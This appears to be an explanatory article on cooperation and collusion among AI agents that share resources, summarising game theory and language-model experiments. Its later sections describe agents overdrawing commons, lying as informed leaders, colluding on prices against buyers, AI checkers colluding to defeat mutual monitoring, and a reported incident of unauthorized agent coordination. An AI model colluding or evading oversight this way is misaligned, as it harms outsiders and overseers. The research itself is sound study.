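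Some students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw their partner's choice immediately. Others played eight short rounds within the minute and saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round. A third group made one choice for the whole minute. The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated, once they had some experience.

| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous play | Eight rounds | One round |
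|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All payoffs together | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In continuous play, the median player responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting early gained almost nothing. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds.

Standard theory predicts that they would never have started. Both players know when the minute ends, so each wants to defect just before the other does, and this reasoning pushes the first defection back to the beginning. Friedman and Oprea explain why it has little force when reactions are quick. Let *x* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *y* the payoff for mutual defection, and *τ* the share of the minute that a player needs to react. A player who never defects first can lose in two ways:

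1. After the partner defects, the player gets nothing instead of *y* until it reacts. This costs *yτ*.
2. The player has also missed the chance to defect first and earn *x* instead of 10 until the partner reacted. This costs (*x* − 10)*τ*.

A player who waits therefore loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)*τ* points. With the hardest payoffs, 18 and 8, this is 16*τ*. A player who reacts within 1% of the minute can lose only 0.16 points, while one who must wait an eighth of a minute can lose 2. People who ignore small losses will keep cooperating in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

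To test this, the researchers had other students play at several speeds, from 2 to 60 rounds a minute. Cooperation did not develop at 2 or 4 rounds. At higher speeds it rose almost linearly as the reaction lag shrank, and at 60 rounds it came close to its level in continuous play.

An AI agent that pursued even tiny gains might still defect early, since the explanation relies on players tolerating small losses. The experiment also had only two players at a time and a resource that never ran down. Players could see exactly what their partners were doing, which turns out to be essential.

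### How noise reverses the effect

"Faster" can mean that players change their actions more often or that they get information sooner. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares these two changes with making players more patient. If players can observe one another perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If their information is noisy, greater patience always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible when players are already patient.

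*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that would both profit from producing less. The firms see only a market price, which depends on their total output and fluctuates continuously for other reasons. The paper proves that the gains from cooperation disappear as the time between the firms' moves shrinks toward zero.

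A made-up example shows why. Suppose some agents see only a noisy reading of total use, and when it looks too high, they punish suspected cheating by abandoning restraint for a while. If one agent cheats for a full day, that day's average reading rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of random variation. To deter cheating, the chance of punishment must rise by 10 percentage points after a day of cheating.

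1. If the agents check and act once a day, they can punish when the reading is about 2.2 standard deviations above normal. This catches a cheat 11.4% of the time and gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time.
2. If they check and act every hour, an hour of cheating brings only 1/24 of the gain. It therefore has to raise the chance of punishment by only 1/24 as much, or about 0.4 percentage points.
3. But an average over one hour is almost five times as noisy as an average over a day, so cheating now raises the reading by only a fifth of a standard deviation.
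4. Cheats and honest agents now produce nearly the same readings. To punish cheats often enough, the group has to accept a false alarm in about 0.55% of hours. Over 24 hours, that adds up to a 12% chance.

| How often agents check and act | False alarms per check | Chance of a false alarm in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Hourly | 0.55% | 12% |
| Every minute | 0.07% | 65% |

Collecting readings all day and judging them only in the evening doesn't solve the problem if agents can see the readings and change how much they take during the day. If the morning's readings are low, punishment is unlikely, so each agent can safely take more in the afternoon. If they are high, the group has to cut back to avoid punishment, and each agent expects the others to do part of the cutting. Both effects encourage each agent to take more from the start.

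Sannikov and Skrzypacz work through a case of competing firms that matches the two-agent running example in different units. Restraint would raise each firm's payoff by 12.5%, equivalent to a rise from 1,600 to 1,800 in the running example. They assume 10% annual interest and enough noise that the average daily price varies by about as much as the price itself. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, they gain at most 1.5%, which would give each agent about 1,624. Very infrequent moves also hurt cooperation, because a cheat then profits for longer, so the best pace lies in between.

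Fines don't solve the problem when the reading shows only the total. If a high reading makes A pay B, B gains by pushing the reading up.

Companies that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this difficulty when they first agreed on a target price. Prices stayed low, and the companies blamed one another. Later their trade association collected each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. The monthly figures averaged out some of the noise and showed which company had cheated.

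A server that logs each agent's requests provides the same kind of information almost instantly, so agents sharing it should benefit from reacting quickly. The danger is greater when agents can see only a rough total, as with a fish stock or people's attention. Cooperation can partly survive if the evidence comes as sudden bad events, such as outages that become more frequent when someone overuses a server. Delaying information can also help, because several readings accumulate before anyone acts on them.

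Agents won't necessarily choose a good pace themselves. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that if firms can secretly choose how often to move, each will move as often as possible to react to the latest prices, and that this destroys their cooperation. Someone would have to set the pace for everyone, for instance by letting agents change their quotas only once a day.

A laboratory test partly supports the theory. In *Frequency of interaction* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019), pairs of participants played the role of competing firms at different speeds. They cooperated most often at the intermediate speed when they could talk at the start, but cooperation was low at every speed when they couldn't.

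### Racing to commit

Speed also makes it easier for agents to bind themselves before the others do. When two of the ten agents tried this at once, everyone ended up with nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this rush to commit first a commitment race. He has in mind agents that care only about the consequences of their options, not about whether someone's malicious behavior created them. Once another agent has bound itself, such an agent makes the best of the situation, however unfair.

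Suppose two agents in the running example could agree to take 30 units each and get 1,800 each. Before they talk, agent A instead binds itself to take 40 units if B takes at most 20, and 60 otherwise. If B takes 20 units, they are worth 60 each and B gets 1,200. If B takes more than 20, it can get at most 900, by taking 30 units worth 30 each. B therefore takes 20, and A gets 2,400.

B could have bound itself to the same rule. If both do so at once, neither finds the other taking 20 units or less, so both take 60 and every unit becomes worthless.

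| | B waits | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1,800 each | A gets 1,200, B gets 2,400 |
| **A binds itself** | A gets 2,400, B gets 1,200 | 0 each |

If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each binds itself with a probability of one-third. They clash one time in nine, and each gets 1,600 on average. This is the same as they would get with no agreement, so the race eliminates the average gain from making one.

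Looking before committing would avoid a clash, but it can put an agent at a disadvantage. If B will look first and adapt, A can safely bind itself and leave B with 1,200. Each agent may therefore prefer to commit without looking, and may do so knowing little about the resource. If A binds itself to 40 units and the server then loses capacity, A can't cut back, whereas agents that vote on their quotas can lower them.

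### Ways to make a clash less costly

A 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, first argued that a superintelligent agent could protect itself by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now defends the narrower claim that a slight overlap between two commitments doesn't have to escalate into a disaster. In the running example, two agents that each insist on 31 units and take no more than that still get 1,798 each. They lose everything only if each punishes the other's extra unit by taking 60.

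Oesterheld and Conitzer have proposed a more general approach, which they call a safe Pareto improvement: changing the agents' instructions so that every outcome is at least as good for all parties as before. The owners in the example could tell their agents to make the same commitments as before, but to take 40 units each if those commitments clash. Each owner then gets 1,600 from a clash instead of nothing, and the average payoff rises from 1,600 to about 1,778. The owners don't need to know how often their agents would have clashed, because no outcome becomes worse for either side.

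This works only if the agents act as if a clash were still ruinous. If they take the new payoff into account, each does better by binding itself whatever the other does. It gets 2,400 instead of 1,800 if the other waits, and 1,600 instead of 1,200 if the other also binds itself. Both would then always bind themselves and get 1,600 each, which is no better than before. So the owners must be able to fix how their agents make commitments, and each must trust that the other has done so.

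DiGiovanni and Clifton address clashes that come from private information. Suppose B has an urgent deadline and would settle for 10 units. If A knew this, it could demand 50, so B hides the deadline and A has to guess how much B will accept. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach, B's program reveals the deadline only if A's program is bound not to exploit it. They prove a folk theorem for agents with such programs, so efficient deals can be stable even when agents start with private information. This assumes that A can verify the deadline and that B can read A's program well enough to see how A will use the information. The agents also have to set up the exchange before either commits to a demand. If A has already bound itself to take 40 units, B gains nothing by revealing its deadline.

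## What language-model agents do in commons experiments

Bargains, commitments and rules help only if agents choose to use them and use them sensibly. Researchers have tested whether language-model agents do this in simulated fisheries, energy systems and simple games. Without rules, the agents often ruin the shared resource, sometimes even when restraint would probably have served their own interests. They usually do better when they can use contracts, mediators or enforceable rules.

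### Five agents and a lake

Many of these experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and tells everyone who caught what.
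3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good.

A run lasts up to 12 months. When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, without shrinking the stock. Agents that do this get 120 tons each over the year, while agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each.

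An agent that overfishes can hurt itself too, because the fish need time to recover. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. To hold the stock steady, the group can then take only 40 tons a month, so each agent's share falls from 10 tons to 8. The fifth agent gains 10 tons once but loses 2 in each of the remaining 11 months, and ends up 12 tons behind. It comes out ahead only if the others cut their own catches to let the stock recover.

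Piatti and colleagues also used two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, for 15 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4 in 40% and Qwen-110B in 20%. Eight other models never preserved the resource for the full year and typically exhausted it within the first two months.

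The agents overused the resource 21% less when they could talk, and most of what they said was negotiation. Models that were better at predicting what other agents would do also tended to sustain the resource for longer.

It also helped to prompt agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization" and present it as a form of moral reasoning, but the prompt also told the agents how large a catch the lake could sustain. Silverio et al. (2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *Reproducibility Study* and found that most of the improvement came from such numbers, and that prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

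Silverio et al. also found that newer small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could preserve the resource. In 2024, only the largest and most powerful models had done this. Many of the early failures may therefore have happened because agents couldn't work out how much they could safely take, a problem that better models or a simple calculation can fix.

These results are weaker evidence of how selfish agents would behave. Piatti and colleagues' instructions encouraged neither cooperation nor greed, so a group that preserved the lake may have calculated well, or its members may just have been inclined to share.

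### Taking more than self-interest recommends

In their energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each of four agents the selfish goal of keeping its own electricity on throughout the run. At night, each needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours more than it had produced during the day, a total of 11 for the group. Each agent could cover this gap by drawing on a shared reserve, cutting some of its own demand, or using the public grid, though it was instructed to limit its grid use.

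The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers varied only how quickly it refilled and measured how far below half full it was on average. They also calculated how purely selfish agents would act depending on how much they cared about later rounds.

| Fastest refill per round (kWh) | Shortfall with language models | Shortfall with selfish agents, discount factor 0.95 | Shortfall with selfish agents, discount factor 0.90 |
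|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0–0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13–36% | 0% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 39–58% | 0% | 58% |

The ranges cover GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. When the reserve refilled fast enough to meet demand, all three models left it in good condition. At the slowest refill rate, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. More than 93% of the energy they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run, so they had protected their early electricity supply at the expense of their later supply.

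With a discount factor of 0.95, selfish agents would have preserved the reserve under the same conditions. This differs from the commons trap, where each user does best by taking more. An agent whose own interest already favors restraint may not need a contract or a fine, and a forecast of the reserve or a calculation of how much the group can safely draw might be enough.

More reasoning alone doesn't reliably fix the problem. At the slowest refill rate, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did no better with it.

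Self-interest, rather than poor planning, might also explain the agents' behavior. The researchers didn't tell them that the run would last 24 rounds. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to expecting about 20 more rounds, and 0.90 to expecting about 10. Agents that expected the run to end after about 10 rounds might have drained the reserve because doing so served their own interests. A forecast wouldn't stop such agents, but a longer stake in the resource might, for example if their owner had to keep using it.

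The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate, since they couldn't talk or see what the others had taken. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. The selfish benchmark is approximate, because the researchers considered only simple strategies that respond the same way in every round.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

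In simple one-shot games, the players know every payoff and have no future to misjudge, so it is easier to tell whether agents give in to temptation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used four such games to compare ways of getting agents to cooperate. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and the other three work as follows:

- In the *public goods game*, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits all of them.
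- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player with the lower price gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets it minus $2. Each player wants to name slightly less than the other, which pushes both down to $2.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. When they played only once, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

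Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- *Repetition.* The same players may meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and they can see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator act for them. They know its plan in advance, and what it does depends on who else has delegated.
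- *Contracts.* Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winner.

A good contract can be simple. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. A defector then gets 1 and a cooperator gets 2, whatever the other player does.

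A good mediator can be just as simple. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and if only one does, it defects for that player. The program for the ten agents in the running example follows the same rule, holding back only if all the other agents run it too.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms, including the fuller version of reputation, can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which mechanism will work best in practice. The table shows average results on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

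| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | almost 100% |

The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated most of what little restraint there was, as skeptics expect. With repetition, mediation or contracts, restraint increased, because agents that used the mechanism well earned more than agents that didn't and came to dominate the population.

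Much of the improvement came from the decline of models that played badly. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice but randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable". Repetition may be the most encouraging case because it reached 99% without anyone enforcing promises.

Reputation was much weaker than repetition, although the main difference between them is that partners change under reputation. Apart from the two Gemini versions, the models failed to cooperate 50–100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In later rounds, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

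That response can spread distrust, since the partner may only have been punishing someone else. Knowing about a partner's earlier partners should help agents recognize such punishment, but the models did slightly worse when they had this information. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though they then had less incentive to cooperate. The models may have struggled with the long histories, so a different format might work better. For now, publishing each agent's record looks like a poor substitute for stable membership when a server's users keep changing.

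The agents were fairly good at designing contracts. Their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded only 50–67% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, and in most games at least one won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time.

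Bargaining would be harder in larger groups. CoopEval's games have two or three players, and everyone knows what each outcome is worth to the others. Players therefore have little to gain by staying out of a deal or exaggerating what they would lose from it, both of which can make bargaining fail when there are many agents.

### Stopping a greedy outsider

Piatti and colleagues tested how a cooperative group copes with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. On a scale where 100 means equal catches, equality fell from 94 to 31, and in some runs the resource collapsed. In one run the paper describes, the newcomer took a huge catch, but the others persuaded it to take less.

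*Restitution Over Deterrence* studied a similar fishery and found that conversation isn't a reliable defense. One greedy outsider emptied the fishery within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When the group could vote to return an agent's catch to the water immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later was less effective.

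An example using GovSim's numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose four members each take 10 tons from a full lake of 100 tons and an outsider takes the other 60. If the group returns those 60 tons at once, they double and refill the lake. If the group expels the outsider but lets it keep its catch, the lake stays empty. Expulsion only prevents later thefts, and the first may already have destroyed the resource.

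Few real resources are as easy to restore. A server can't recover the computing time an agent has already used, and a person can't recover an hour spent reading messages. To prevent overuse, a server could hold large requests in a queue until the group has checked them. For attention, a fine or a forfeited deposit might deter the next offender, but it wouldn't restore the lost time.

The vote also creates a new danger that any three members of a group of five could take an honest member's catch by calling it excessive. The communities Ostrom studied dealt with this kind of abuse partly by giving users an easy way to settle disputes. A group of agents would need a similar safeguard, such as a rule that the group can return only the part of a catch above a set quota.

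Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. This suggests that persuasion may improve as models do, but it can work only if the outsider listens. Returning the catch works even if the outsider ignores every message.

### Agents that write their own laws

The vote in that experiment was a rule the researchers had supplied. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own rules. His version of the fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, again has five agents and up to 12 rounds, but each agent now needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent can cover a shortfall from its savings, but it starves when they run out.

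After each harvest, any agent can propose a law, written as a short Python program. Laws can limit catches, fine members, move money between them or expel them. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled members don't count as starved.

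| Condition | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Scarcity | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When there was enough for everyone, writing laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 groups to 30 of 40. Each condition had only five runs for each of eight models. The difference looks statistically significant by itself (*p* = 0.035), but not after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211), so the true benefit could be much smaller.

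Escaping a commons trap makes everyone better off, but under fatal scarcity someone has to lose. A catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so once the lake has shrunk that far, no limit on catches can save all five. The group could expel one member, but that member would have every reason to refuse.

The agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Across the three conditions, 35% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of proposals that would have expelled a member named on the ballot. Agents were less willing to expel themselves than to expel others. One Qwen model supported its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview showed that another agent would have to leave, but only 3% when it would itself have to leave.

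Agents' support for an expulsion depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on the same removal law under different conditions. It won support 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when it would expel someone only in a later round. Showing the agents the full code did not close the gap. An agent trying to remove a rival could therefore disguise the expulsion by making it depend on a condition that hadn't been met yet.

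Rehm gave some groups under fatal scarcity a shared treasury of 100 units. A group that kept the lake healthy would fall short by at most 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury could keep all five members fed. It raised the share of groups that survived from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept every member. More reasoning also raised survival to 27.5%, but all of those groups survived by expelling someone.

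Even with enough money, 29 of the 40 groups failed. They still had to limit their catches, and they had to pass a law to share out the fund because the simulation didn't distribute it automatically.

### Leaders, votes and imitation

Groups that struggle to agree on rules may do better if they have a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. In groups of eight, four agents ran for office and the other four voted. The candidates' personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, and each candidate proposed a policy for the lake. Every agent received the winner's policy but still decided for itself how much to catch.

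Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. With GPT-4o, the kind of leader also mattered. These runs could last up to six cycles, and an equality of 1 means that all agents caught the same amount.

| Leader | Total catch | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
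| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, cares about self and group | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Groups did better under a good permanent leader than under an elected one, and did worse under a competitive leader than with no leader at all. Elections mostly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader, since voters usually preferred candidates that cared about the group.

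Some of the benefit may have come from the candidates. Half the agents in these groups were candidates, and some of them had instructions to put the group first, so they might have limited their fishing even without a leader. But this can't explain the success of the permanent leaders, because one leader with instructions to put the group first nearly doubled the total catch even though the other seven agents had ordinary instructions.

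Leadership also helped larger groups. Every group of 20 GPT-4.1 agents without a leader emptied the lake in the first cycle, while 90% of those with elected leaders lasted all six cycles. The much larger groups that Willis and colleagues studied had no leaders or rules, so nobody knows whether elections would have saved them.

Leaders and votes can give a group a shared target. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues' *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents could also learn by seeing how well some of the others were doing. The researchers didn't tell them how their choices affected their payoffs, so they had to work this out from experience. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and vote on a norm for the whole group.

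Gupta and colleagues then switched off some of these features. Groups with neither voting nor information about others' success lasted an average of 16 rounds out of a possible 50. Groups that could only learn from successful members lasted about 18, and groups that could only vote lasted about 27. When the agents began with selfish attitudes, groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds on average, and sometimes outlasted groups with both voting and imitation.

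Copying successful agents can be harmful because the agent with the biggest catch looks the most successful until the fish run out. A vote gives the group a target before that happens. In CoopEval, copying high earners increased cooperation because contracts and mediators had already made cooperation profitable. So a group that wants its members to learn from one another should probably set up its rules first.

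The evidence on punishment in this study is weaker. Cooperation collapsed faster when Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off partway through a run, but they ran this test on agents that followed simple programmed rules, not on language models.

Agents can also restrain themselves too much. When the fish grew back quickly, groups of smaller models that started out altruistic sometimes caught so little that members starved. A norm such as "preserve the lake for future generations" doesn't specify how much agents can safely eat, which is another reason to give them numbers.

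### What the simulations do for the agents

These experiments solve much of the enforcement problem in advance. CoopEval automatically collects every payment a contract requires, Rehm's simulation runs every law as written, and GovSim reports each catch truthfully. The agents can't hide their catch, ignore a ruling or send a second copy of themselves to fish. The results therefore show whether agents will use institutions that already work, but provide little evidence on whether anyone could make them work.

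This simplification may be reasonable for a server that logs every request and can refuse any of them, but it is much less realistic for a fish stock or for people's attention. In the prisoner's dilemma contract described above, a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 and must pay 2. Cooperation is the better choice only if the payment is collected at least half the time. CoopEval doesn't test what agents do when they know that collection may fail.

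The election experiments come closest to testing unreliable information. Only the leader saw the true catches right after each harvest, and in some runs the agents' instructions allowed them to lie. For GPT-4o, allowing lies lowered the average total catch in groups with elected leaders from 179 to 168. But the true figures became available in later cycles, so a lie could mislead other agents only briefly. An agent that could hide its catch permanently would be harder to stop.

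The agents' instructions can matter as much as the rules. In Rehm's voting tests, adding one sentence could raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* describes a game about shared computing power in which researchers asked some agents to choose as if others would follow the same rule. This could make them more cooperative, but the results also depended on how the request was worded, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better than stronger ones.

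When several companies share a server, each writes the prompt for its own agent, and one of them may tell its agent to take as much as it can. Simulations that include a deliberately greedy agent are therefore a better guide to such a server than simulations in which the researcher gives every agent the same cooperative prompt.

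## Who gains when AI agents do cooperate

When agents that share a server agree to use less of it, few outsiders have reason to object. But if the agents are sellers who agree to sell less, they form a cartel, and their customers pay higher prices.

### The same game with buyers

Suppose the ten agents in the running example each decide how many units to sell, and the price is 120 minus the total number sold. The earlier figures still apply, but the price now replaces the value of a unit.

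Now the buyers matter too, because they gain the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay for it. The most eager buyer would pay almost 120 for a unit, the next slightly less, and so on. With this price formula, the buyers' total gain is half the square of the number of units sold.

| | Sellers compete | Sellers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | about 109 | 60 |
| Price | about 10.9 | 60 |
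| Sellers' total gain | about 1,190 | 3,600 |
| Buyers' total gain | about 5,950 | 1,800 |
| Combined gain | about 7,140 | 5,400 |

When the sellers hold back, they gain about 2,410 and the buyers lose about 4,150. Cooperation that benefits a group at the expense of outsiders is called collusion. Hammond and colleagues list it as a third type of failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict. We can't tell from the agents' own payoffs whether they are colluding, because those payoffs are the same whether the agents share a server or run a cartel. Outsiders can also benefit from joint restraint. If ten agents agree to send people fewer messages, the recipients are better off.

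Collusion can also defeat safety measures. Some developers want AI systems to check one another's work. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two such systems are in a prisoner's dilemma if each is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither reports, and that cooperation between them then defeats the check. The researchers' finding that transparency helps agents cooperate is then a reason to limit what the systems know about each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated without authorization in a security incident that July.

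### Pricing agents that collude on their own

Economists worried about collusion between pricing algorithms before language models could set prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three coauthors showed that programs using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, could learn to charge prices above the competitive level. The programs punished price cuts by lowering their own prices, then gradually returned to high prices. But they needed long training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

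Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

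The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. One prompt included a note that lower prices usually bring more sales. The other instead repeated the instruction to protect profits, and it led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the second prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

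Fear of a price war seems to be part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs to a chosen period. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. This suggests that the notes affected the agents' choices and didn't just justify them afterward.

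Other experiments show that this kind of collusion is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize long-term profit and "shortsighted" agents to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two shortsighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
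| One patient, one shortsighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A mild instruction to care less about the future may not prevent collusion. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, prices hardly changed.

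Buyers benefit from the drop in prices with four or five sellers, and ten sellers would probably find it even harder to collude through prices alone. But the devices that help ten agents share a server could also help ten sellers form a cartel. Each seller could run the conditional program described earlier, with units sold in place of units taken. The code would at least be evidence of an agreement, whereas the agents in these pricing experiments never made one.

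### Using institutions against collusion

Institutions can also be designed to protect outsiders. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that firms run by language models divided the market between them when choosing how much of several products to sell. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested two remedies for this in markets with two firms.

One measure against collusion was a written ban in the agents' prompts. The other was a public set of rules that specified penalties and how a firm could return to good standing. Software checked market results for signs of collusion, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. It didn't change the firms' decisions directly.

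In 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with neither a written ban nor enforced rules, and in 5.6% of runs with the enforced rules. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The researchers designed both the rules and the tests for collusion, so the experiment doesn't show that firms would adopt such rules voluntarily. Firms would have little reason to, since collusion makes them richer.

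### When the powerful make peace

Outsiders can lose more than money. European powers often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves fairly peacefully. Treaties and a balance of power helped keep the peace in Europe, but it would have been a disastrous mistake for a people facing colonization to rely on treaties for the same protection. European powers often excluded even their local allies from the deals they made with one another.

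The analogy challenges a hopeful argument about advanced AI. Hanson has argued for preserving institutions such as law, because AIs that use the same laws as people to keep the peace among themselves would also have a reason to respect people's rights. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace.

The comparison fits AIs that pursue their own goals better than it fits agents that serve people. If agents faithfully represent their owners, the outsiders are people who have no agent, or whose agents have less power than the others.

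### One agent with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one member of a group has more power than the rest. Four language-model agents drew on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left.

Each agent scored a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind. Taking another $3 therefore raised its score for that round by 0.25 and lowered each of the other three agents' scores by 0.75.

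In the basic version, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. Borah then gave one agent more power in three ways:

- A *boss* chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit.
- A *king* also chose last and could take everything that remained.
- An *informed king* had the same power and also told the others how much was in the pool. It could lie.

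The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per condition.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | Informed king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

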